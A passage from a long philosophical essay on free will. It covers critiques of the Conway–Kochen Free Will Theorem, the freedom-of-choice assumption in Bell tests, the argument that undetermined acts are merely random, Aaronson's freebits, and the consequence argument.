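Second, Goldstein and colleagues use a simple model to refute Conway and Kochen's further claim that chance can't account for the particles' behaviour either. In the model, the answers on Earth are (1,1,0), (1,0,1) or (0,1,1), each with probability 1/3. If the direction on Mars matches one of the three on Earth, the particle on Mars gives the matching digit. If it matches none, the particle gives 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. The model satisfies SPIN and TWIN. The probabilities on Mars are always 2/3 for 1 and 1/3 for 0, whatever the experimenter on Earth does, and the probabilities on Earth don't depend on Mars.

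Conway and Kochen had argued that the random numbers might as well be drawn in advance, which would make them part of the past, so the proof would apply again. But each of the 1,320 combinations of settings would need its own draw, and a particle could not use the right one without information about the distant setting, which would violate MIN. Kochen suggested to one of the critics that MIN should require the actual answer, and not only its probability, to be independent of the distant choice. The critics could not see why a theory with chance in it should have to satisfy that.

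The model also shows that a particle can be free in the theorem's sense and random in the ordinary technical sense. Conway and Kochen distinguish free behaviour from random behaviour by saying that only free behaviour can be "twinned" in this way, but the answers in the model are twinned even though a fixed table of probabilities governs everything.

Other critics have examined the theorem's assumptions. According to *Constraints on determinism* (2014), it shows that four things cannot all hold: determinism, the independence of each result from the distant setting, the freedom of the settings, and the results that nature gives. A determinist can give up either the independence of the results or the freedom of the settings. Defenders of the de Broglie–Bohm theory give up the independence, which is why Conway and Kochen conclude that the theory can have no relativistic version. Hossenfelder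 calls it circular to look for free will in quantum indeterminism, because the argument for indeterminism assumes that experimenters are free. Landsman (2016), in *On the notion of free will in the Free Will Theorem*, thinks that the theorem is vulnerable, especially as a proof of indeterminism, because it relies on an undefined notion of free will.

Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, tries to remove the assumption. Experimenter B goes through the 40 triples in a fixed order while a computer displays what *θ* predicts for each. B stops at the first prediction that breaks the SPIN rule and measures that triple. The measurement must obey the rule, so the prediction is wrong. B makes no choices, and a computer could replace him. The procedure resembles the box that turns on whichever light the forecaster did not name.

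This argument probably won't convince a committed determinist. The computer needs a value of *θ* for each of the 33 directions given the same past, and according to the 2006 paper, the free will assumption was needed only to secure those values. Someone who thinks the past allowed only one measurement can still deny that the other values exist.

### The same assumption in Bell tests

Nobody has carried out the experiment in the theorem with human choosers on two planets, but physicists have run many Bell tests, which rely on a closely related assumption. A Bell test checks local realism, the view that particles carry definite properties and that nothing influences anything else faster than light.

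Aaronson's *Bell inequality violation finally done right* explains the test as a game. Alice and Bob each have a detector with a switch they can set to 0 or 1 and a lamp that lights up red or green. A source between them sends one particle to each detector. They win a round if their lamps match, unless both switches are set to 1, in which case they win if the lamps differ.

If local realism is true, each particle carries an instruction for each switch position. Alice and Bob can win all three of the combinations 0 and 0, 0 and 1, and 1 and 0 only if all four instructions are for the same colour. But then the lamps also match when both switches are at 1, and Alice and Bob lose. No set of instructions wins for more than three of the four combinations, so over many rounds with evenly mixed settings Alice and Bob can win at most 75 percent of the time. Quantum mechanics allows about 85 percent.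 Physicists usually report a score *S*, which is eight times the winning rate minus four. The limit on *S* is 2 for local realism and 2√2, or about 2.83, for quantum mechanics.

The 75 percent limit depends on the settings having nothing to do with the instructions. If *λ* stands for whatever the particles carry, and *x* and *y* for the two switch positions, the assumption is

*p*(*λ* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*λ*)

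This means that someone who learns how the switches are set learns nothing about what the particles carry. Physicists call this condition measurement independence, freedom of choice or sometimes "free will".

Moreno, Polino and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without it in *Bounding Freedom of Choice via Causal Network Embeddings*. Their source in effect tosses three fair coins in each round, one to set the colour of Alice's lamp, one to set her switch and one to set Bob's switch. Bob's lamp gets the same colour as Alice's unless both switches are at 1. Alice and Bob then win every round, with a score of 4, without using quantum mechanics.

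Their records would look normal, with each combination of settings turning up in about a quarter of the rounds. Yet the assumption fails badly, because the three coins have eight possible results with probability 1/8 each before anyone looks at the switches, and only two with probability 1/2 each afterwards. According to Moreno and colleagues, one can't tell from the data of a standard Bell test how strongly the settings depend on the source. They propose a larger network with additional sources, which puts limits on the dependence but requires assuming that those sources are independent.

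A much weaker link would also be enough. On the measure that Moreno and colleagues use, the coin model has a dependence of 3/2, while the minimum needed to reproduce a score *S* above 2 is (*S* − 2)/4, or about 0.21 at the quantum limit. Some physicists accept a dependence of this kind. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, describes superdeterminism as the view that measurement independence fails, and considers intermediate positions on which it fails only partly. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) presents a deterministic theory in which this failure is compatible with the experimenters' free will.

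### Gamers, quasars and random-number generators

Bell suggested that people could choose the settings, though in the 1970s he thought it impractical. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) describes the BIG Bell Test, which tried this on 30 November 2016. About 100,000 people typed 0s and 1s in an online game that tried to predict their next digit and rewarded them for being hard to predict. Twelve laboratories on five continents used the resulting 97,347,490 choices to set measurements on photons, atoms and superconducting circuits in 13 experiments. Most of the experiments strongly contradicted local realism.

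Two of the laboratories, in Vienna and Munich, also ran their tests using quantum random-number generators to choose the settings. Other physicists have used light from space. Handsteiner (2016), in *Cosmic Bell Test*, used light from Milky Way stars. Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, used light from quasars, the bright cores of distant galaxies. Two telescopes on La Palma collected the quasar light, and whether each photon was redder or bluer determined the setting.

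| What chose the settings | Where | *S* (local realism allows at most 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Vienna | 2.639 |
| Quantum random-number generator | Vienna | 2.643 |
| Players | Munich | 2.427 |
| Quantum random-number generator | Munich | 2.413 |
| Quasar light, first pair | La Palma | 2.65 |
| Quasar light, second pair | La Palma | 2.63 |

The scores differ between laboratories because the equipment differs. In both Vienna and Munich, the difference between people and machines is smaller than the experimental error.

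Each method has a weakness. The light from the first pair of quasars set out about 7.8 and 12.2 billion years ago, so any mechanism that linked the settings to the particles must have acted at least 7.8 billion years ago, unless something tampered with the photons on the way. The corresponding limit for the Milky Way stars was only about 600 years. Human choices are slow enough that a signal from a player could in principle have reached a distant detector before the measurement, since light crosses the Earth's diameter in 43 milliseconds. The collaboration therefore fed the same choices to many experiments at once, so that a conspiracy would have to work in all of them. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) adds that most of the 13 tests needed further assumptions to count against local realism.

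Abellán and colleagues say that the project closed the "freedom-of-choice loophole", the possibility that hidden variables influence the settings. Their claim depends on the assumption that human choices are free, and the results give no evidence for that. If every player had been a deterministic automaton whose typing had no connection with the particles, measurement independence would still have held and the scores would have been the same.

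The players' digits were not very random either. About 52 percent were 0s, and adjacent digits differed 64 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent for a fair coin. This need not matter for a test of local realism, provided that the players' habits are independent of *λ*. A player whose typing is easy to predict can therefore meet the condition as well as anyone else. The condition does not require a wish to beat the program, and a quasar meets it in the same way as a player.

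Free choice does not even guarantee the condition that settings and hidden variables are uncorrelated. Abellán and colleagues point out that the condition would fail if people chose with complete freedom and their choices then influenced the particles. They warn against taking the condition's name literally.

### A legitimate but narrow use of "free"

Physicists have a good reason to want the condition. Abellán and colleagues compare a Bell test to a randomised trial. A doctor testing a drug assigns it by coin toss, because if healthier patients tended to get the drug, it would look better than it is. The toss has to be unrelated to the patients' health, but it doesn't have to involve deliberation. In a Bell test, the settings have to be unrelated to what the particles carry for the same reason.

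The condition also has practical uses. In *Randomness Rules in Quantum Mechanics*, Aaronson describes protocols that expand a short random seed into a longer string of bits, guaranteed to be random unless nature uses faster-than-light communication to bias them. The guarantee holds only if the devices have no advance information about the seed.

The word "free" is appropriate here because it comes mainly from mathematics. Bell described the settings as "in some sense free variables", meaning values that a theory takes from outside instead of calculating. In that sense the weather is a free variable in a theory of thermostats, but not in a theory of the atmosphere. Bell saw that the boundary can move. One could treat the detector's magnets as external, or only the knobs that control them, or only something in the experimenter's brain. In the last case the setting is only correlated with a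 free variable, and how closely depends on how accurately the experimenter carries out the intention.

A Bell test needs its settings to be independent only of the particles' hidden properties, and the diner's orders could meet that condition. But Colbeck and Renner's general definition requires a free choice to be independent of everything outside its causal future, including the chooser's own tastes and reasons. By that definition, the diner's order would be free only if it had nothing to do with his dislike of alcohol.

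## The argument that an undetermined act is merely random

Suppose the past does not fix what the diner orders, so that with the same tastes, the same mood and the same menu he might have asked for whisky. Conway and Kochen would count his order as free. Many philosophers think it would be less free than an ordinary order, since nothing about him would explain why he asked for one drink and not the other. If they are right, and if incompatibilists are also right that determined acts are not free, then no act can be free:

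1. The past and the laws of nature either determine an act or do not.
2. If they determine it, the agent could not have acted otherwise, so the act is not free.
3. If they do not determine it, the act is random.
4. If the act is random, it is not up to the agent.
5. An act that is not up to the agent is not free.
6. Therefore no act is free.

Premise 1 is a matter of logic, and hardly anyone disputes premise 5. Compatibilists reject premise 2, but many have defended the later premises, which together imply that free will requires determinism.

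David Hume held in the eighteenth century that liberty, in any sense opposed to necessity, is the same thing as chance, and that chance does not exist. R. E. Hobart gave a fuller version in "Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It", published in the journal *Mind* in 1934. For Hobart, an act belongs to a person because it comes from that person's character and motives, so an act that came from nothing would not be theirs in any sense worth having. A. J. Ayer similarly argued in 1954 that if it is an accident that I choose as I do, then it is only by chance that I did not choose otherwise, and it is irrational to hold me responsible (quoted in *Free will is compatible with randomness*, Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic, 2016). According to *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), van Inwagen calls this half of the argument the "Mind argument" because objections to chance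 often appeared in that journal.

The argument moves from "not determined" to "not up to the agent" through the word "random", which must therefore mean the same thing in premises 3 and 4. If it means only "undetermined", premise 3 is trivially true and premise 4 assumes the conclusion; if it means "outside the agent's control", the reverse holds. In the technical sense, where a random event has a definite probability, both premises are substantive. Some philosophers grant that a free act has a probability but deny that this puts it outside the agent's control. Others deny that an undetermined act must have a probability.

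### A thousand replays

Van Inwagen supports both premises with a thought experiment, the rollback case, which he published in 2000. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, the past does not determine which she will do, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in shortly before her choice, lets it run again, and repeats this a thousand times. In the figures that *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays. After a thousand she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. (Each total is one more than the number of replays, presumably because it includes the original choice.)

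Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching would become convinced that the next replay is a matter of chance. But the next replay starts from the same state as the original choice, so the original choice must have been a matter of chance too, and would have been even if God had never replayed anything. Van Inwagen still believes that we have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, so he thinks something must be wrong with this argument. He can't find the mistake, and he therefore calls free will a mystery.

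The figures certainly look like coin tosses. In 1,001 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads usually falls within about 16 of the expected 500.5, and 493 is well inside that range. But van Inwagen made the figures up, and Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, asks why we should expect anything like them. She breaks his argument into three claims:

- As the replays went on, the proportion of lies would very probably converge to a definite number.
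- If it would converge, Alice's lying had a definite objective probability before she chose.
- An act that has a definite objective probability beforehand is not free.

Other philosophers had mostly argued about whether a probability rules out freedom. Buchak objects to the claim about convergence.

Van Inwagen expects the proportion of lies to converge because of the law of large numbers. If independent trials all have the same probability of success, the chance that the observed proportion of successes differs from that probability by more than any given margin shrinks to zero as the number of trials grows. The law applies to Alice only if she already has a fixed probability of lying, which is what the replays were supposed to establish. Without that assumption, she might lie once, tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and so on. She would then have lied in 10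 percent of the first 10 choices, 91 percent of the first 100, about 9 percent of the first 1,000 and about 91 percent of the first 10,000. The proportion would never settle, and nothing in van Inwagen's set-up makes such a series unlikely.

Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of a very long run of replays: the proportion settles somewhere between 0 and 1, every choice is the same, or the proportion keeps changing. None of them looks much like free will. If Alice told the truth every time, we would suspect that something determined her choice after all. If the proportion kept changing, we could not compare her to a biased coin, but we would not understand her choices any better. This is partly because a tally leaves out her reasons. Perhaps she told the truth 493 times because she thought of a friend who trusted her, and lied 508 times because she thought of the harm the truth would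 do. The numbers could have been the same if she had chosen for no reason.

### Luck

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* presents the luck objection, if Alice's choice to tell the truth is undetermined, there is a possible world exactly like ours up to the moment of choice in which she lies. Nothing about Alice before that moment, and nothing else in the world, accounts for the difference. The difference is therefore just luck, and she can't be responsible for what she does. The objection infers "not up to the agent" directly from "undetermined", without using a tally or a probability, so Buchak's criticism does not apply to it.

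Event-causal libertarians reply that an undetermined act can still have causes. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never develop it, and a person's reasons might likewise cause a decision without making it inevitable. In the encyclopedia's example, Elena judges the reasons for one action to be stronger than the reasons for another, and decides on the first. Her judgement causes the decision, but until she decides there is a chance that the reasons for the other action will cause her to choose it instead.

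This seems a good answer to Hobart. Elena's decision didn't come from nowhere, and if somebody asks why she made it, we can say that she thought the reasons for it were stronger. We can't say why she acted on the stronger reasons when the weaker ones might have prevailed. The luck objection is about this, and it is not clear how much it should worry us, since we usually accept an explanation of a smoker's cancer without knowing why another smoker didn't get it.

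A second objection is more awkward for anyone who defines free will as the absence of determination. It compares Elena with a counterpart whose judgement does determine her decision. Both women weigh the same reasons, and in both the judgement produces the decision. If the counterpart's decision is not up to her, it is hard to see how a chance of deciding differently makes Elena's decision up to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that even if indeterminism does no harm, it is not clear that it helps.

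### Kane on effort

Robert Kane tries to show that indeterminism does help, by looking at moments of conflict. Someone believes she ought to do one thing, is tempted to do another, and makes an effort to resist. Kane supposes that the strength of this effort is indeterminate, like the position or momentum of a particle, and that the choice is therefore undetermined. He compares her with a man who hits a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will break, the man may well be responsible if it does, because he did what he was trying to do.

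The comparison works only if she resists. If she gives in, she has failed at what she was trying to do, and the choice looks like bad luck. Kane later proposed that a person in such a conflict makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice, so that she succeeds at one of them either way. Critics object that although we often try to decide *whether* to do something, it is less clear what it would mean to try to decide *to* do it. They add that trying to make two incompatible choices at once does not seem rational.

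A deeper problem is that the man breaks the tabletop freely only if he swings at it freely. If the woman's choice gets its freedom from her effort in the same way, the effort must already be free, and we need an account of how. Kane answers that her earlier free choices shaped the character behind the effort, and that we generally endorse the choice our effort produces. But endorsing a choice afterwards can't make the earlier effort free, and a person's first free choice has no earlier ones behind it. Alfred Mele, who also rejects the luck argument, suggests that a person could become responsible gradually. Suppose a small boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, though there was a chance he would. He seems to deserve at least a little credit, and that may be enough to start the process.

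Kane also denies that there could be another world with exactly the same past. He argues that if the strength of an effort is indeterminate, it makes no sense to say that two efforts are exactly alike. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji reply that the luck objection works just as well for two worlds that are as similar as the indeterminacy allows.

The tabletop example still shows that premise 4 is false as a general claim. Even if the glass had only a 60 percent chance of breaking, the man broke it. A person can therefore have some control over an undetermined outcome. But the man's control consists in aiming at that outcome and hitting hard enough to make it likely, and he would have had at least as much control if the glass had been certain to break.

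### Randomness as a pattern and as advice

Calude and colleagues accept that free will requires, or almost certainly requires, indeterminism, and argue that randomness does not undermine free will. On their definition, an agent chooses freely if at least two options are possible for her in the circumstances and she has full control over which she chooses. They distinguish two meanings of "random". In the first, an event is random if a chance process produced it. In the second, which they prefer, outcomes are random if they show no discernible pattern.

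Randomness in the second sense comes in degrees and has no maximum. Any sequence of nine binary digits, for example, contains three equal digits at evenly spaced positions, and longer sequences contain more regularities of this kind. Calude and colleagues conclude that "pure randomness" is an empty concept and that arguments against free will are unsound if they rely on it.

But the determined-or-random argument doesn't need pure randomness in this sense. It concerns how a single decision came about, and a single decision has no pattern. The distinction is still useful because we can infer little about control from a record without a pattern. Someone who sets out to type unpredictable keys and succeeds is in control of the typing.

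To show how randomness could enter a decision, the paper describes an agent who uses a random-number generator in one of four ways:

- She looks at its output and ignores it.
- She treats the output as advice and then makes up her own mind.
- She lets the first output settle whether a second one will make the decision for her.
- She hands the decision over to the generator completely.

A person who consults a random generator keeps control of her choice if she ignores the output or treats it as advice. A diner who glances at an app that suggests drinks at random, and then orders what he likes, orders as freely as he would have without it. A person may lose control by letting the generator decide, but no more than by letting a friend decide.

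This is surely right, but the luck objection concerns a different case, in which the undetermined events are part of the agent's own deciding. If Alice's decision whether to lie depends on undetermined events in the neurons she thinks with, there is no separate step in which she looks at the result and decides whether to follow it. Calude and colleagues leave this case out when they say that an agent can make random decisions only by using a random generator. Their definition also requires full control, so they can show at most that an agent who already has full control can keep it despite randomness. They admit that the conclusion depends on free will being possible.

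### Undetermined without a probability

Aaronson accepts that an act with a fixed probability is not free. He imagines a robot that uses radioactive decays to generate random numbers. He doubts that anyone would seriously say the robot had lost its free will if a computer simulation replaced the decaying atoms and nothing else changed. But he thinks an event can be undetermined without being random, which leaves a gap in the argument that every act is either determined or random. By contrast, according to Calude and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Eddington wrote in 1939 that there is "no half-way house" between random and correlated behaviour. Karl Popper, however, thought the claim that nothing lies between chance and determinism was dogmatic and absurd.

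Programmers have to take the difference seriously. Aaronson describes a program with a bug that appears only when its random-number generator returns 3456. The program would probably run thousands of times before the bug appeared. A bug that appears when a user types 3456 is much more serious, because nobody knows how likely users are to type that number, and it may be the only number some user cares about.

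In his lecture, Aaronson makes the point with two classes of problems from computer science. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly by tossing coins, with a small probability of error. NP is defined using an imaginary machine that can branch into several continuations at each step and answers yes if at least one branch leads to a yes. Suppose a lock has 2^100 combinations, only one of which opens it, and we ask whether it can be opened. The branching machine answers yes, because one of its branches finds the combination. A machine that picks a single combination by tossing coins succeeds with probability 2^−100. Computer scientists can reason about all the branches without assigning them probabilities, so if "undetermined" simply meant "random", he says, we could have BPP but not NP.

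The branching machine shows that open possibilities without probabilities are a coherent idea, but not that anything in nature works this way. It is a mathematical device, and the definition of NP does not specify which branch would occur if somebody built one.

A student in the lecture objected that one could simulate the free agent many times and infer a probability distribution from its choices. Aaronson answered by asking what happens if, as in real life, we can't repeat the trial. That is a reasonable answer about what forecasters can know, but it doesn't address the rollback case, where God can repeat the trial as often as he likes. Buchak's answer is better. If the proportion of each choice never settles, even unlimited repetition doesn't reveal a probability.

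### Freebits

Aaronson also suggests where in physics Knightian uncertainty might come from. Quantum mechanics gives definite probabilities for any measurement on a system whose state we know. But we don't know the state the universe was in at the Big Bang, and no known law gives probabilities for it. In classical physics a good enough predictor could in principle measure the relevant details, but in quantum mechanics the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown state.

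The proof is short. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in any combination *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ of two basic states. A copying machine would have to turn |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, so the machine would turn the combination into

*a*|0⟩|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩|1⟩

whereas two real copies of it would be

*a*²|0⟩|0⟩ + *ab*|0⟩|1⟩ + *ab*|1⟩|0⟩ + *b*²|1⟩|1⟩

These are the same only if *a* or *b* is zero. A predictor who can't copy the qubit has to measure it, which yields a single bit and destroys the rest of the information.

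Aaronson calls a qubit a "freebit" if even the most complete physical description of it involves Knightian uncertainty. Its history must run back to the early universe without passing through anything that a predictor could have measured harmlessly. If the uncertainty in a beam of light comes from a drifting laser in the next room, the predictor can measure the laser, so that uncertainty doesn't make the light a source of freebits. His best candidates are photons left over from the early universe, though he sees problems with them. If freedom depended on these photons, a person deep in a mine, where the photons don't reach, would presumably not be free while down there.

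A freebit could affect a decision if the brain amplified it. A single photon might shift a few molecules near one of a neuron's sodium-ion channels, the channel might open, and the neuron might fire and set off others. Neuroscientists do not know how long this would take or whether it happens. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the whole picture, and that it would be false if every qubit on Earth turned out to have a measurable origin.

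### Aaronson's prediction task

In an appendix, Aaronson turns this kind of freedom into a formal task for a predictor. We choose a class of systems, such as all human beings, and specify which behaviours the predictor must forecast, which inputs it may see, such as everything the person sees and hears, and what it may do to the system. Its actions must be restricted, because otherwise it could kill the subject and correctly forecast that he will not move.

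The predictor studies the system until some time *t*. It must then supply a rule that gives, for any future inputs, a probability distribution over the system's future behaviour. Call this forecast 𝓔. We compare it with 𝓓, the distribution that an intelligence would give if it knew the exact physical state of the system and its surroundings. The distance between them is

½ Σ |𝓔(*x*) − 𝓓(*x*)|

where the sum runs over the possible behaviours *x*. A forecast of 60 to 40, when the true odds are even, is off by 0.1. The predictor succeeds if, for every system in the class, the distance is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If for every ε and δ above zero there is a predictor that succeeds after some finite time, the class is "mechanistic". Otherwise it is free.

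This definition does better on the radioactive switch than the earlier negative definitions because it counts a forecast of the right probabilities as a success. Aaronson notes that radioactive nuclei, thermostats and digital computers all count as mechanistic, so the switch, the thermostat and the chess program are not free. He thinks the weather is probably mechanistic too, since a butterfly could change whether a storm hits Shanghai next year but would hardly change the probability of a storm. The same may be true of the pendulum. Whether human beings are mechanistic depends on facts about the brain that nobody knows yet. But if the diner's brain amplifies freebits, the sleepwalker's presumably does too, so the definition would not distinguish them.

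Aaronson doesn't claim that it could. He says he is at most investigating plausible necessary conditions for free will, and he gives an example of why they may not be sufficient. A computer program converses as well as a person and settles close decisions using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If the gerbil's movements involve Knightian uncertainty, the program is free while the gerbil is connected and mechanistic when we unplug it, though the program is equally intelligent either way. Aaronson considers this the most serious objection to his picture. He replies that we can swap the gerbil for something else without changing the program, whereas it may be impossible to separate a brain's microscopic noise from its thinking. That might explain how a brain differs from the gerbil arrangement, but not why the noise would give the person more control.

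Another objection is that every system is either predictable or random. Consider a predictor that starts with every possible computer program as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates as it observes. If some program of length *L* describes the probabilities of a person's choices, the predictor eventually does as well as if it had known that program from the start, and the number of serious errors it makes is at most roughly proportional to *L*. Someone making this objection can say that whatever the predictor still can't predict is random. Aaronson answers that a person may die before the predictor has learned enough. If a brain takes 10^14 bits to describe, about one for each synapse, the predictor would have to learn some 40,000 bits every second of an 80-year life.

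The reply shows how much Aaronson's freedom depends on what a predictor can find out. His formal definition assumes a "true" distribution 𝓓, which exists for free systems as well as mechanistic ones. If God repeatedly rolled the universe back to exactly the same quantum state, freebits included, quantum mechanics would give the probabilities of what happened next, and the proportion of replays in which Alice lied would converge to a definite value. So an act that depends on freebits still has a probability given the complete past, though no physical predictor could ever learn it. Aaronson might reply that we shouldn't take God's view of the universe. He explores Carl Hoefer's idea that we may regard a present choice as fixing some microscopic facts about the past, in which case we can't hold the past fixed while we vary the choice. Without such an unusual account of time, freebits don't weaken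 the rollback argument.

### Uncomputable choices

Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, deny the two-way split in a different way, by proposing that free will is a third causal principle whose results no algorithm can compute. They think that neither determinism nor chance leaves room for free will. Even a law that gives only probabilities puts a kind of pressure on an agent, they argue, because over many choices the agent must come close to the expected proportions. This seems to be a mistake, as the law of large numbers does not make any particular choice more or less likely.

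Nayakar and Srikanth's model combines two influences on an agent. Nature pushes towards one option through desires and drives, and the agent's understanding recommends another. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how far the understanding prevails. In the simplest case, where understanding recommends the good option and nature the bad one, the agent chooses the good option with probability α. A saint has an α of 1 and always does good, so is both perfectly predictable and perfectly free. A "conscientious criminal" with an α of 0.5 knows what is right and does it half the time. Nayakar and Srikanth say that the criminal's randomness is a sign of little free will rather than none.

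The paper argues that α is in general uncomputable, using the familiar example of an agent who hears a prediction and does the opposite. But the saint seems free because understanding wins over temptation, and that would be just as true if α were computable. Uncomputability also does not make an outcome undetermined or up to anyone. The probability that a suitable universal computer halts on a random program is a definite number whose binary digits no algorithm can generate, but a switch that followed those digits would be no freer than one that followed Hossenfelder's function. Nayakar and Srikanth say that their third principle would look deterministic from the standpoint of a more powerful theory. They also think that the process is extra-physical and that no experiment could demonstrate it, so nobody could use it to sort free systems from unfree ones.

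### Two systems with the same odds

All these proposals look for a property that an undetermined act has in addition to being undetermined. They have to, because undetermined events have nothing in common except that the past does not fix them. Radioactive decays are undetermined. So would be the outputs of Hossenfelder's function, events without probabilities, events without causes, and decisions that a person's reasons made likely but not certain, if any of these exist. No general account of control could follow from the fact that an event is undetermined. Nor does it follow that every undetermined event is out of control, as premises 3 and 4 together assert.

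Under the definition, whether an act is free depends only on *p*(act | past), the probability of the act given the complete past. The act is undetermined, and therefore free, if this probability is strictly between 0 and 1 or does not exist. Suppose Alice is weighing a friend's trust against the trouble that honesty will cause, and the probability that she tells the truth is 0.7. A box next to her contains a radioactive atom and a counter. If the counter registers a decay within 1.74 half-lives, the box plays a recording of the true answer, and otherwise it plays a recording of the lie. The probability of a decay in that time is 1 − 2^(−1.74), which is also 0.7.

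On the negative definition, Alice and the box are either both free or both unfree, and a thousand replays would produce similar tallies for each. For this reason, Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would call exercises of free will. That is true if libertarians can appeal only to the indeterminism. But we can easily tell Alice and the box apart by giving them new information. If Alice learns that the truth would put an innocent person in danger, her probability of telling it may fall to 0.05, while the box's probability stays at 0.7 whatever we tell it.

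This difference concerns how the probability of an act would vary with the agent's reasons. A defender of the definition might point out that it is still a difference in probabilities, but the negative definition leaves it out. Adding it as a condition would be a first step towards a positive definition. The same condition would also distinguish a determined Alice, whose probabilities were always 0 or 1 but changed with her reasons, from the thermostat.

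The determined-or-random argument does not show that the negative definition is incoherent, since the radioactive switch satisfies it. The definition is wrong because it counts the switch as free. Together with the luck objection, the argument supports the claim that being undetermined is not enough to make an act free. To show that free will itself is incoherent, it would have to prove that determined acts are never free and that undetermined acts are never up to anyone, and the man who breaks the tabletop is a counterexample to the second claim.

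People who talk about free will, however, often make two demands that contradict each other. They want the whole past, including everything about the agent, to leave two choices open, and they also want something about the agent before the choice to settle which one it will be. Compatibilists give up the first demand. Event-causal libertarians give up the second, and accept that Alice's reasons explain why she told the truth but not why she didn't lie. Agent-causal libertarians say that Alice settles the choice herself when she makes it, and that no earlier event does.

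## Specifying which alternatives must be open

People who want the past to leave a free act open usually want this because they think a free agent could have done something else. A positive definition can require this directly, but "could" is as incomplete as "predictable". The diner could have ordered whisky in the sense that the restaurant sold it and he had the money. In another sense he could not have, if the state of every atom in his body that evening led to lemonade. A definition must specify whether it requires alternatives and, if so, which facts to hold fixed when judging what they were.

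### Holding the whole past fixed

Van Inwagen's consequence argument, first published in 1975, is the main reason for holding everything fixed. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world in the remote past. We have no control over the laws or over what happened before we were born. According to *A master argument for incompatibilism?*, the argument rests on the principle that any consequence of things beyond our control is itself beyond our control.

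In a more formal version, N*p* means that *p* is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. Two rules govern N. By rule Alpha, if *p* is a necessary truth, then N*p*. By rule Beta, if N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), then N*q*. Let *P* be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were people, *L* the laws of nature, and *A* the statement that the diner orders lemonade.

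1. If determinism is true, *P* and *L* together entail *A*, so *P* → (*L* → *A*) is a necessary truth.
2. By Alpha, N(*P* → (*L* → *A*)).
3. Nobody has any choice about the remote past, so N*P*.
4. By Beta, from 2 and 3, N(*L* → *A*).
5. Nobody has any choice about the laws, so N*L*.
6. By Beta, from 4 and 5, N*A*. The diner had no choice about ordering lemonade.

Beta seems to hold in ordinary cases, but Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample in 1996. In an ordinary case, if nobody has any choice about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2100, or about whether such an impact would end all life, then nobody has any choice about whether life ends that year. For the counterexample, suppose nobody tosses a certain fair coin. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then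 imply that nobody had a choice about its landing neither way, yet anybody could have made it land one way or the other by tossing it.

Van Inwagen responded by redefining N. Roughly, N*p* now means that *p* is true and nobody can do anything that might result in its being false. Somebody could toss the coin, and it might land heads, so the counterexample fails. The remote past and the laws still seem to satisfy N.

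This leaves the premises about the past and the laws. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, say that traditional compatibilists deny one or the other, and that either denial has theoretical drawbacks. David Lewis denied the fixity of the laws in a limited sense. He thought that if the diner had ordered whisky, some law would have been broken shortly beforehand, though not by the order itself. Lewis's view is consistent, but it implies that people have abilities they could use only if a small miracle had happened first.

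If a definition adopts van Inwagen's reading of "could", nobody in a deterministic world is free.

### "She would have, if she had chosen to"

G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer suggested a reading that is much easier to satisfy. On this conditional analysis, the diner could have ordered whisky if he would have ordered it had he chosen to. To check this, we imagine a slightly different situation in which he chooses whisky, and there he orders it. It makes no difference that the past ruled that situation out, so he could have ordered whisky even if determinism is true. A compatibilist who reads "had a choice about" in the same way can also reject rule Beta, since a different choice would have changed the order but not the past or the laws.

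Roderick Chisholm objected in the 1960s that the conditional can be true of someone who could not have done otherwise. If a murderer would have spared his victim had he chosen to, but could not have chosen to, it seems to follow that he could not have spared the victim. A defender might reply that the murderer could have chosen differently because he would have if he had chosen to choose differently, but then we can ask whether he could have made that earlier choice, and so on without end.

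Keith Lehrer gave a more concrete case. Someone offers him a bowl of round red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and it makes him unable to choose one. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so he would have taken a sweet if he had chosen to, but he cannot touch them.

List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, adapts an argument of Lehrer's to show that "he can" does not mean the same as "he would succeed if he tried". Suppose that Lehrer does not try to take a sweet, and that if he does not try, he cannot take one. It follows that he cannot take one, but not that he would fail if he tried.

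Some recent compatibilists appeal to dispositions instead of conditionals, holding that a person can do something if she is disposed to do it when she tries in suitable circumstances. In reply, List describes a pianist who generally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. The pianist still has the general disposition, but it is of little help at the audition.

These counterexamples seem decisive against the conditional as an account of open alternatives, but it is still useful for describing how choices are connected to actions. A man chained to his chair lacks that connection and Lehrer has it, so a definition will probably need both the conditional and another condition on what the agent can choose.

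### Frankfurt's case for dropping the requirement

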